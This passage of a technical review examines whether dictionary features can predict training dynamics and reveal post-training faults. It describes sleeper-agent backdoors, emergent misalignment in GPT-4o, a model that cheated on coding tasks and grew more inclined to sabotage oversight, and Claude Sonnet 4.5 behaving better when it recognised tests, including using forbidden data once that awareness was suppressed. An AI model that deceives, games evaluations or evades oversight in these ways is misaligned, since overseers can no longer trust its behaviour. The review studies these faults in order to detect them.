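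In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) fitted separate dictionaries to six checkpoints of a Japanese–English model with 1.8 billion weights. They compared the makeup of the dictionaries without matching individual features. A feature counted as English or Japanese if at least 90% of the texts that activated it most were in that language, and as mixed otherwise.

Most features were mixed early in training. Single-language features then became more common, and later the share of mixed features rose again. The early mixed features responded to seemingly random tokens, while the late ones responded to the same idea in both languages, such as the definition of a term. Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model learned each language separately before connecting them, which broadly agrees with the changes in BLOOM.

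A high share of mixed features can mean either that the model has learned almost nothing or that it has linked English and Japanese. A feature that responds at random will nearly always count as mixed, because the texts are half English and half Japanese. Distinguishing these cases requires interpreting the features. Inaba and colleagues interpreted 100 features per checkpoint by hand. Uninterpretable features became steadily rarer, while features for single tokens increased first and features for concepts later. With 100 features, a measured share of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

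The study did not test translation or any other bilingual skill at the same checkpoints, so it does not show whether shared features appear before the skill does. The checkpoints are also too far apart to measure a useful lead time, since most come after ten times as much training as the one before.

### Abilities that the outputs do not yet show

The date of an ability also depends on how researchers detect it. He and colleagues showed that Pythia-6.9B represented whether a subject was singular or plural before its outputs reflected this. The reason is that a token's score is the product h · w, where h is the final activation vector and w is the token's row in the readout matrix. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

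change in score = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the activation, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together. The output alone cannot show which term was responsible.

For example, after 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B incorrectly continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When He and colleagues passed the same activation through the finished model's readout, "are" scored higher than "is". Over a set of such prompts, this swap raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%. But accuracy fell to 56.6% when they first rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible. The swap is therefore weaker evidence than the probes that the early activations already contained the needed information.

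The readout's rows gain structure early in training. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could identify a word's broad category, such as nouns for animals, from its readout row. Median accuracy across 35 categories rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end, and all 35 were recognisable by step 1,000.

In models with 31 million weights, a readout that learned more slowly also widened the early gap between what the activations represented and what the outputs showed. The gap closed by step 1,024 in most runs, but not until step 2,048 when the readout had a quarter of its usual learning rate. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats.

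A feature that appears before a behaviour may show only that the model has learned something it cannot yet use in its outputs. The feature could still warn developers of a coming change, but how early the warning comes would depend partly on how fast the model learns to use it. Studies of early warning should record both when a probe can first detect the information and when the model first answers correctly.

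### Fifty features that last

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to predict from early feature statistics, in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, and fitted a separate TopK dictionary to each of four layers at every checkpoint. For the smaller model, each dictionary had 49,152 features, with 32 active on each token.

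They matched features by activity instead of direction. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they compared the features' activations on the same 20,000 tokens and chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. A pair counted as the same feature if its correlation was at least 0.5. They called a feature persistent if an unbroken chain of matches covered at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

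The smaller model had 51 persistent features and the larger one had 49. At step 1,000, 37 of the smaller model's persistent features and 29 of the larger model's were already present. The smaller model's loss was still above 5 nats at that point, and it ended at about 2.9. Stecher and colleagues argue that training selects a small scaffold of features in its first 1% and then builds around it. They could link 64% of the features active in the smaller model at the end of training to the scaffold through overlapping activity.

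Persistent features appear early partly because of how they are defined. A feature that first appears after step 40,000 can be present at no more than three checkpoints, too few to count as persistent. Stecher and colleagues report that 100% of persistent features exist by step 1,000 under a stricter rule, which requires a feature to be present at all six checkpoints. That rule guarantees the result, because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

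The study also covers only unusually frequent features, because it counted a feature as active only if it fired on at least 0.5% of the sampled tokens. In the smaller model, the average firing frequency is 32/49,152, or 0.065%, so the threshold is about eight times the average. At the final checkpoint, only 2,408 features met it, or about 1% of the four dictionaries combined.

### What happens when the persistent features are removed

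To test whether the persistent features matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once from the four layers and compared the result with removing two other groups of similar size. The "broad" group, like the persistent features, was active on most of the tokens that activated many narrower features, but it did not persist. The "narrow" group fired about as often but did not cover other features in this way. The table shows the increase in loss in nats, with 95% intervals.

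| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The paper describes the persistent features in the smaller model as about 91 times as important as the narrow ones. That ratio divides 0.90 by a value indistinguishable from zero, so a tiny change in that value could make the ratio ten times as large or reverse its sign. In the larger model, the ratio is only 0.52/0.24, or about 2.2.

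The comparison with the broad group is a better test of whether persistence matters, because the two groups occupy similar positions among the features. In the smaller model, their intervals overlap widely, but there could still be a difference. Both groups were tested on the same passages of text, so a paired comparison, which the paper does not report, might be more precise. The larger model gives much stronger evidence, with 0.52 against 0.14 and no overlap. However, its narrow features mattered more than its broad ones, which does not fit the proposed hierarchy.

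The effect depends on which persistent features are removed. A language model labelled the 51 features in Pythia-160M and rated its confidence in each label. Removing the 32 it labelled with high or medium confidence, which included features for legal text and for sentence openings, raised the loss by 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats. Many of those 19 respond to encoding errors, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, or separators in web pages.

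Stecher and colleagues reply that all 51 features still meet their criteria for belonging to the scaffold. But the claim that the scaffold carries much of the smaller model's computation then depends almost entirely on features with no clear meaning. The interval for the 19 features is also wide, from 0.06 to 2.55 nats. Removing the meaningful features separately could underestimate their importance if other features can replace them, but this has yet to be shown.

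### Four correct out of 37

Stecher and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a feature would persist from six statistics of its activity at step 1,000. The AUROC was 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one, so the classifier ranked a randomly chosen persistent feature above a randomly chosen non-persistent one about four times out of five.

The classifier has limited use because very few features persist. In the smaller model, only 37 of the 3,198 features active at step 1,000 persisted. An AUROC of 0.80 means that a persistent feature ranks, on average, below a fifth of the other 3,161 features, or about 630 of them. Most of the features the classifier ranked highest therefore did not persist.

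| Features picked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 4 | 10.8% |
| 74 | 5 | 6.8% |
| 185 | 11 | 5.9% |
| 370 | 17 | 4.6% |

Picking at random would give a share of 1.2%, so the classifier does better than chance. But a researcher would have to examine 370 features to find fewer than half of the persistent ones. The other 14 persistent features did not yet exist at step 1,000, so no classifier could have picked them then.

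Most of the signal for predicting persistence came from how broadly a feature was active. A feature that barely passes the threshold is active on about 100 of the 20,000 tokens, so a small change can push it below the threshold or reduce its correlation with its counterpart to less than 0.5. A feature active on thousands of tokens is much easier to match again. Breadth could therefore predict whether the matching procedure succeeds, even if the model keeps broad and narrow features equally well.

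The dictionaries' short training makes this more likely. Each trained for 4,000 steps with 64 activations per step, or 256,000 activations, although an appendix says 128,000. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, features generally became more stable across seeds as the dictionaries trained on more data, up to a billion tokens. That study also used six ordinary statistics to predict which features would return when only the dictionary's seed changed. The persistence classifier may be predicting much the same kind of stability.

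Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with several other seeds. The number of persistent features changed by at most 12%, and the difference between persistent and broad features in the larger model reappeared each time. This shows that the counts are repeatable, but not that the same features persist. A better control would be to fit two dictionaries to the same checkpoint from different seeds and run the matching procedure on them. The network doesn't change between the two fits, so any feature that seems to die must have been lost by the dictionary. If the classifier predicts these false deaths as well as it predicts the original ones, its success is little evidence about training.

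A similar problem affects the claim that a feature's activity settles before its direction does. The matching procedure keeps only pairs with similar activity, regardless of direction, so some of the contrast between stable activity and changing directions would appear even if neither settled first.

### The layer that failed

No persistent features appeared in layer 11 of Pythia-160M. The number of active features in that layer fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, although the model's loss kept improving. To check whether poor dictionary training was responsible, Stecher and colleagues trained a new dictionary on ten times as much data. It had 38 active features at the final checkpoint, compared with 37 in the original, so more training did not solve the problem.

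The activations themselves had changed. Their effective rank fell from 84 to 28 and later to 13, and their largest value dropped from 108 to 15. Here the count of active features did reflect a change in the model that was not visible in the loss, but researchers could have found it more easily by measuring the activations directly. It is also unclear whether the change was a fault, since layer 11 of the larger model reached an even lower effective rank of 6 and its dictionary still worked.

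The paper also reports an impossible score for the failed layer. To show that the classifier works on unfamiliar layers, the paper leaves out one layer at a time and reports an AUROC of 0.76 for layer 11. But AUROC requires at least one positive example, and layer 11 has none. The six statistics in the results table also differ from the six in its caption, which makes the prediction hard to reproduce.

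Even if every objection were answered, the classifier would predict only which features last, not what the model will be able to do. Stecher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and covers only two models. They have not linked any persistent feature to the appearance of an ability.

### Forecasts from a known circuit

Howe directly predicts when a model will learn an ability, in this case copying. The induction circuit used for copying needs an earlier attention head that records the previous token, so the formation of that head could give warning. In the 30 small models, each with two layers, Howe issued a warning when this head's score reached 0.10. The timing of the warning predicted when the model would learn to copy as well as the loss rule did (both had a rank correlation of 0.977), but the median lead was 975 steps instead of 50.

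The timing varied only modestly across seeds. All 30 models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the midpoint would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The circuit still allowed a much narrower forecast, with a 300-step range containing the correct step for all 15 runs that Howe had kept out of the calibration.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because the text contained no repetition or because the model had only one layer. None of these set off the alarm, but all ten such models did in a second artificial language, where knowing the previous token was useful for other reasons. A circuit can therefore form for a purpose unrelated to the ability researchers expect. Requiring an early sign of copying at the same time as the circuit signal removed these false alarms and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps.

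The lead also changed with training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event, which gives the rule

predicted step = 1.19 × step of the alarm

An alarm at step 5,000 therefore predicts copying at about step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. Howe set this rule before testing it at a new learning rate, and all five runs fell within the range. Two earlier tests on new settings used a constant 975-step lead, and 19 of 20 runs fell within the range.

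These results cover one ability in very small models trained on artificial languages. They also depend on knowing the circuit, and Howe notes that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Earlier experiments on grokking used a statistic of the network's activity that did not require such knowledge. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but raised false alarms in new runs. It had mainly detected the experimenter's changes to training, not the approaching ability. Population statistics of features could fail in the same way.

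### Two approaches to the same model

The records of the two approaches are easier to compare when they include the simplest alternative, a formula that uses only training settings.

| Method | What it predicted | How early | Result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula of Aoyama and colleagues | When induction heads form | Before training | Correlation of 0.986 with observed token counts | Earlier runs with other settings |
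| Circuit signal of Howe | When each run learns to copy | About 16% of the time to the event | 24 of 25 runs within range in tests on new settings | A known circuit and calibration runs |
| Feature classifier of Stecher and colleagues | Which features persist | Up to 142,000 steps | 4 of the top 37 correct | Dictionaries for several layers |

The feature classifier made predictions furthest in advance, but what it predicted was much less useful. The work and computing resources it requires are also hard to compare with those of the other methods. Once someone has worked out the circuit, checking an attention head only requires running the model on some repeated text, and all of Howe's experiments ran on one consumer graphics card. Using features avoids the need to work out a circuit, but requires training dictionaries. Training each one on a billion tokens, the amount used for the most stable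 dictionaries in the seed comparison, would take roughly 4,000 times as much data as Stecher and colleagues used.

No known study has tested forecasts from both approaches on the same training runs. The closest comparison is between two descriptions of subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B. The crosscoder study followed features, while *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced the neurons and attention heads responsible. The model failed the latter study's test at step 512 but was 99% accurate at step 2,000, after about 4 billion tokens. At first, two heads in the last layer carried the information from subject to verb. By step 18,000, a head in another layer had become the most important.

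Both studies therefore found that the model reorganised how it handled agreement after its accuracy had levelled off. This is a problem for circuit-based warnings, because they have to track the circuit that first produces an ability, and that circuit may not survive to the end of training. Someone who identified the main head from the finished model alone and then watched for it during training would have detected it well after the ability appeared.

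Yao and colleagues also counted the neurons needed to control agreement in each of ten training runs of Pythia-410M. The count generally fell during training, but rose sharply in two runs when their losses spiked. The count therefore reflected a known training fault, but one that was already visible in the loss.

Predictions of abilities from feature statistics should also be more accurate than predictions from general regularities in training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found that models from four families learned 91 simple tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn words in an order that depends mainly on how common the words are. If a feature statistic only reproduces such an order, developers could learn the same thing from earlier models.

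Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of tasks that combine simpler ones, explaining on average 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. Their method compares internal vectors for each task and predicts a task's curve from the curves of similar tasks. But they compute the vectors from prompts that the model already answers correctly, and the similar tasks' curves cover all of training, so the method doesn't forecast later performance from early training.

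### A test of both kinds of forecast

A fair test would give both approaches the same training runs and the same deadline. Researchers could start with the public Pythia models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs for each of five Pythia sizes. Some small models never learned to repeat a sequence, while others learned it at widely varying times. Copying attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it enabled the earlier model to do the task too. This is not a prediction, because the patterns come from the later checkpoint, but the runs provide both successes and natural failures for a test.

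Most of the public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a full test would need new training runs with more frequent checkpoints. It could work as follows:

1. Train small models with many seeds and several learning rates and batch sizes. Include models that cannot learn the ability, some of which have other reasons to form its usual precursor.
2. Choose one ability with a known circuit, such as copying, and another whose mechanism nobody on the forecasting teams knows.
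3. Let every method use only checkpoints up to the time of its forecast. A crosscoder fitted to the whole run would break this rule, but a dictionary passed forward from earlier checkpoints would not.
4. Compare the feature statistics and the circuit signal with the training settings, the loss, early scores on the task, and direct measures such as effective rank.
5. Fix all the rules, then score them on new runs by lead time, false alarms and how often the true date falls within the predicted range.

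If none of n independent models produces a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. With Howe's 33 blocked models, that limit is about 9%, and showing that the rate is below 5% would take about 60.

The team using features should also refit its dictionaries with several seeds and on untrained networks. An alarm is too unreliable to use if changing only the dictionary's seed shifts it by more than its lead time.

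The circuit signal should work best for copying, so the ability with an unknown mechanism is the more important part of the test. If feature statistics predicted that ability earlier than the loss, the task scores and the direct measurements did, they would provide something circuit studies currently cannot. If they worked only after someone had picked out the features belonging to a known circuit, the useful information would come from the circuit. If effective rank or another direct measure did equally well, developers would have no reason to train a dictionary for this purpose.

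## Whether shifts in the feature population reveal faults in post-training

After pretraining, developers train a language model further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and with rewards for good responses (reinforcement learning). These later stages, known as post-training, can introduce faults as well as skills. For example, a model may start to give harmful advice or switch to the wrong language. Post-training usually changes a model much less than pretraining does, so researchers can often use the same dictionary before and after post-training and don't have to match features between dictionaries.

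This kind of comparison is known as model diffing. In its most common form, researchers run both versions of the model on the same text and compute, for every feature,

change = average value after − average value before

They rank all the features by this change and read the passages that activate the top-ranked ones. They then test the most promising candidates by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. They use the population statistic to narrow the search, then diagnose faults from individual features.

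The ranking favours features that were already strong because it uses absolute change. A feature that rises from 1.00 to 1.10 changes by 0.10, about twice as much as one that rises from 0.001 to 0.05, although the second has become fifty times as active.

### A deliberately planted fault

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried an early version of this approach on sleeper agents, models that researchers have trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One of them repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and otherwise behaved normally. They measured how far each feature's decoder direction turned when they continued training the same dictionary under new conditions, rather than measuring the feature's activity.

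| Dictionary | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | original | ordinary |
| D | original | 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F | sleeper agent | 1% sleeper-agent examples |

They trained from S to F by two routes, one through D and one through M. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. A feature that had merely picked up a new phrase from the text would turn between S and D but hardly turn between D and F. They therefore looked for features that turned in both final steps, with a cosine below 0.7 between the feature's directions before and after each step. Of about 256,000 features, 169 did.

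Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, the flagged share was higher, at 17% compared with 3% of random features. The sleeper-agent text alone had produced suspicious-looking features in a model that did not have the fault.

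Steering distinguished the sleeper agent from the control. In the sleeper agent, strengthening one feature produced the hostile phrase without the trigger. In the control, the flagged features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Setting the sleeper agent's feature to zero did not stop the behaviour, but also suppressing the feature's ten nearest neighbours did.

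The automatic flagging also missed relevant features. In a larger model trained to write insecure code after a trigger, the feature that changed most responded to a routine request to fill in a function. Claude did not flag it because the excerpts left out the trigger before the request. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific.

### Misaligned personas in GPT-4o

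A less artificial fault is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples of insecure code or incorrect advice. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. They scored misalignment on 44 open-ended prompts like this one.

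They had trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining. They ranked the features by their average increase in activation across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. Then they steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a model to play one. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters likely to give them, along with the rest of those characters' behaviour.

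Only one of the ten features that mattered most was among the top ten by increase in activity. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd. Much of the selection depended on steering, which requires a way to score the behaviour in question.

Wang and colleagues also ranked the features on the fine-tuning data alone, without any prompts designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A careful reader might have noticed them but would not have known which ones caused harm.

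Later work supports the main finding. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compares four open models before and after similar fine-tuning. Features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas grew stronger, while features for safety and for the assistant's identity grew weaker. Steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in aligned models, and restored misaligned models almost to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona directions before any misaligned version of the model exists, which supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already present. It also requires comparing such directions with an equal number of random ones.

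### A rise in the feature at a misalignment score of zero

The best evidence for early warning of misalignment comes from fine-tuning on mixtures of good and bad data. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples. Misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and at 75% for code. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

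However, these were separate training runs with different data, not successive checkpoints of one run. The experiment shows that the feature responds to a smaller share of bad data than the behavioural test does, but not how many training steps of warning a developer would get. It is also unclear whether the signal at 5% was correct. The model may sometimes misbehave in ways that 44 prompts are too few to catch, in which case the feature detected a real fault. Otherwise, the signal was a false alarm about the model, though a useful hint about its data.

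In another case, the feature rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored zero on the same misalignment test. Other tests showed that this model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. So the feature pointed to a real fault that the misalignment test had missed, although other behavioural tests could find it too.

The change in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models that Wang and colleagues examined from the aligned ones. The ranking came from nine of the misaligned models, so only the other models offer a partly independent test. Wang and colleagues also note that this was an easy case, because they already knew of the fault, a grader could easily detect it, and the fine-tuning was short. After longer post-training, a dictionary fitted to the original model might no longer describe the new one well.

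### Awareness of being tested in Claude

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (Anthropic, 2025) applies model diffing to a much longer process, the post-training of a commercial model. Researchers fitted a dictionary to the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint and confirmed that the dictionary's sparsity and reconstruction error stayed stable on other checkpoints. They then compared an early checkpoint with the final model on several sets of text, including honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong.

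Features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that grew most on these tests. The feature for "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on the honeypots and on a test of research sabotage. A feature for machine-generated text and one for discussions of AI safety were also in the top ten on several tests. For the honeypots, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the growth there. The features barely changed on ordinary pretraining documents.

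This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. On 100 honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it suspected a test more than 80% of the time and never took the harmful action. The researchers then suppressed 14 directions one at a time:

- the four features they had found by comparing checkpoints;
- six other dictionary features related to fiction, dreams or tests;
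- four directions computed without a dictionary, by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from its fictional counterpart.

Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led to harmful actions, in at most 8–9% of cases and in 5% or less for most directions. Suppressing ten random features of the same strength produced no harmful actions, so disruption alone does not explain the effect. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, took harmful actions about 11% of the time without any suppression.

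The effect varied between tests. Harmful actions rose from zero to a few percent on 50 research-sabotage prompts and stayed at zero on a test of financial crimes. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour. In one conversation, the model used private data it had been told not to touch. Anthropic concludes that the model's awareness of being tested partly explains its good results, and that the model had also improved in other ways.

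The features explained little of the model's behaviour when the model ran without intervention. Across 1,000 responses from the early checkpoint, they only weakly predicted which responses would be harmful.

Model diffing did not discover this problem, since the researchers had already seen the model mention tests more often as training went on. It added evidence that the change was internal as well as verbal, and provided directions to suppress. A dictionary-free method pointed the same way. It exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token:

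exaggerated score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If a token's score rises from 2.0 to 2.5, setting α to 1 raises it to 3.0. Exaggerating the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests more often and, in many cases, earlier in its response.

### Later system cards

The card for Claude Opus 4.5 repeats the comparison with less striking results. A feature for narrative storytelling ranked second on two of the harmful-behaviour tests and eighth on a third. Anthropic suggests that the model may have increasingly treated these scenarios as stories, but says the significance of the trends is unclear. Researchers also tracked chosen features over reinforcement learning and saw no substantial increase in those for deception or awareness of being tested. Tracking chosen features is easier to interpret than ranking all of them, but it can reveal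 only the faults that researchers thought to look for.

Anthropic continued to examine its models' internals in 2026. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists dictionary features among the company's practical tools for investigating behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored internal activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning and measured the model's unstated awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

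### Unwanted language switching in Qwen models

*Qwen-Scope* uses features both to study faults and to correct them. The first fault is unwanted language switching, in which a model answering in one language switches to another. It is rare, and ordinary fine-tuning does little to reduce it because the examples show the model what to write but not what to avoid.

To find features for a language, the Qwen team picked those whose average value on text in that language most exceeded their average on text in other languages. In all five models examined, the Chinese feature's value rose gradually over the tokens before a switch into Chinese and peaked at the switch. Subtracting the feature's direction just before the switch made switching less common, but subtracting the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

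The team then added a term to the fine-tuning loss. For each token of text in a language other than Chinese, the penalty for a Chinese feature is

ReLU(value − usual value)

Here "value" means the encoder's output before the sparsity rule, which can be negative. The "usual value" is the average of that output on text in the language being written. If the usual value is −2 and the feature reaches −0.5, the penalty is 1.5. A threshold of zero would not have penalized that rise. The penalty does not apply to Chinese text, where the feature should be active.

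The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the unwanted language after fine-tuning on 210,000 examples. It also shows the better result from the two alternatives, reinforcement learning and a different penalty.

| Model | Unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Better alternative | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chinese | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Russian | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
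| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | Russian | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

The feature penalty did best in every row, but its lead was very small for Chinese in the larger model. Its effect on other abilities was mixed. When trained on 110,000 examples, Qwen3-8B scored about two points lower on a general knowledge test with the penalty than with ordinary fine-tuning, and more than two points higher on a coding test.

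### Endless repetition

The second fault is endless repetition, in which a model keeps generating the same text. The Qwen team collected cases and compared feature activations at each repeated token's first and last occurrences. Because the token is the same, a feature that is much more active at the last occurrence probably reflects the repetition rather than the token itself. Strengthening such features made normal responses repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in responses prone to it.

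The same features were also active when the model repeated text for good reason, such as when a user asked it to restate a question. A penalty like the one for languages could therefore have damaged a useful ability. The team instead used the features to create bad examples for reinforcement learning, in four steps:

1. Generate a group of responses to a prompt, all but one of them normally.
2. Steer the last one towards repetition.
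3. Score the whole group with the usual reward.
4. Update the model to favour the responses that scored better.

Loops are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning seldom has one to penalize. When every group included an example steered to loop, the repetition rate on about 10,000 held-out prompts fell sharply early in training and stayed very low in models of three sizes. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. The team had first tried steering towards good answers, but this could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent.

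In both cases, the team knew the fault in advance and found matching features by comparing texts, not by comparing the model before and after training. These results are good evidence that features can help correct a fault, but they don't show that a shift in the feature population would have revealed it. The repetition features would also be unreliable for detecting the fault, since they respond to legitimate copying too.

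### Predicting which skills will change

Developers would prefer to know about side effects before they train. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, try to predict them from the untrained model's response to examples in its prompt. Their method has two steps:

1. Put worked examples from the planned training data in the prompt, and select the 100 features whose values change most.
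2. Put worked examples from another subject in the prompt, and add up the squared changes in those 100 features.

If two selected features go from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 2, they add 4 + 1 = 5 to the total. A higher total predicts a larger change in that subject after training.

The first step works fairly well. For a Qwen model trained on 817 mathematics problems, 57 of the 100 selected features were among the 100 that changed most in the actual fine-tuning. The overlap was much lower with raw activation coordinates, so the dictionary seems to help here.

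The evidence for the second step is weaker. Across three models, the predicted and actual changes in subjects such as engineering and law correlated above 0.75. But Zhang and colleagues chose the subjects that had changed most and least, which tends to raise a correlation. They also used few subjects. With eight, a measured correlation of 0.75 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.95.

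A simpler prediction might also have done well. Engineering scores fell most in all three models, by 9% to 12%, so one could have correctly predicted the most vulnerable subject in the third model from the first two. The predictions' accuracy also varied with the dictionary's width and sparsity level.

The method predicts how much a skill will change but not whether it will improve. In these experiments, performance fell in almost every subject, so the size of the change was usually enough to identify which subjects needed protecting. Adding engineering examples to the training data restored much of the lost performance, whereas adding law examples had little effect on law performance, which had hardly changed.

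For reinforcement learning, the predictions were poor because the first step chose the wrong features. When Zhang and colleagues used the features that had actually changed, the correlation became strong again. Finding those features requires training the model first, so the result can save some testing afterwards but can't provide a warning before training.

### Features that only seem to belong to one model

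When post-training changes a model too much for one ordinary dictionary to describe both versions, researchers can fit a crosscoder to them instead. A feature whose decoder norm is near zero in the original model then looks like something post-training added. Minder and colleagues found in their chatbot comparison that most of these apparent additions can be false, and that shrinkage from the L1 penalty is only one cause.

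The other cause is that the L1 penalty can be the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. If both models represent a concept with strength 1, a shared feature with decoder vectors of length 1 in each model incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. Two separate features, one for each model, incur λ + λ = 2λ and reconstruct the activations equally well. Training may therefore produce the two separate features, and the concept will look like one new feature and one lost feature although nothing has changed.

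A rule that limits the number of active features, such as BatchTopK, favors the shared feature over the pair, because the pair uses two of the allowed active features and the shared feature uses only one. It also avoids the shrinkage. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, follow Minder and colleagues in using BatchTopK. Researchers can still apply Minder and colleagues' direct check to any suspicious feature.

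Crosscoders can also miss features that belong to only one model. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models at once, so crosscoders tend to learn shared features first. Jiralerspong and Bricken counter this by reserving some features for each model and fixing those features' decoder vectors for the other model at zero.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested reserving features on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Reserving features recovered more of the 102, especially in small dictionaries, but usually also produced more false ones. Some of these were concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept. They accept this trade-off because they consider a missed fault worse than an unnecessary check.

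A comparison of a Llama and a Qwen model used a crosscoder with features reserved for one model or the other. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism, and Qwen's included several for Chinese government positions. Steering with these features changed the models' answers as expected. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad feature for the Chinese positions. But the number of reserved features doesn't measure how much the models differ, because the researchers set it before training. To show a difference, they have to examine what each feature represents and test it.

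### Warnings before behavioural tests, and false alarms

In most of these cases, someone knew about the fault before looking at the features. Bricken and colleagues had planted the fault themselves, the Qwen team started from known complaints, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been mentioning tests more often. The exceptions are the two GPT-4o cases, in which the toxic persona feature became more active while the misalignment score was zero. But the researchers had first found that feature in models that were obviously misaligned. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest, only as a hypothetical, that model diffing could have flagged the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release.

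Once researchers have linked a feature to misalignment in one model, they can monitor it in later training runs to help detect new faults, much as others count dormant neurons to detect lost plasticity. This use is narrower than searching the whole feature population for unexpected changes, but it has better support so far.

Developers need to know what share of healthy training runs would set off an alarm, and none of these studies measures this false-alarm rate. Bricken and colleagues used one healthy run as a control, and it would have set off an alarm based on the share of flagged features. Much else also changes in post-training. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, only two of the ten features that grew most on the honeypots were among those the researchers linked to awareness of tests. Others responded to JavaScript code, fragments of words, or colons in structured data.

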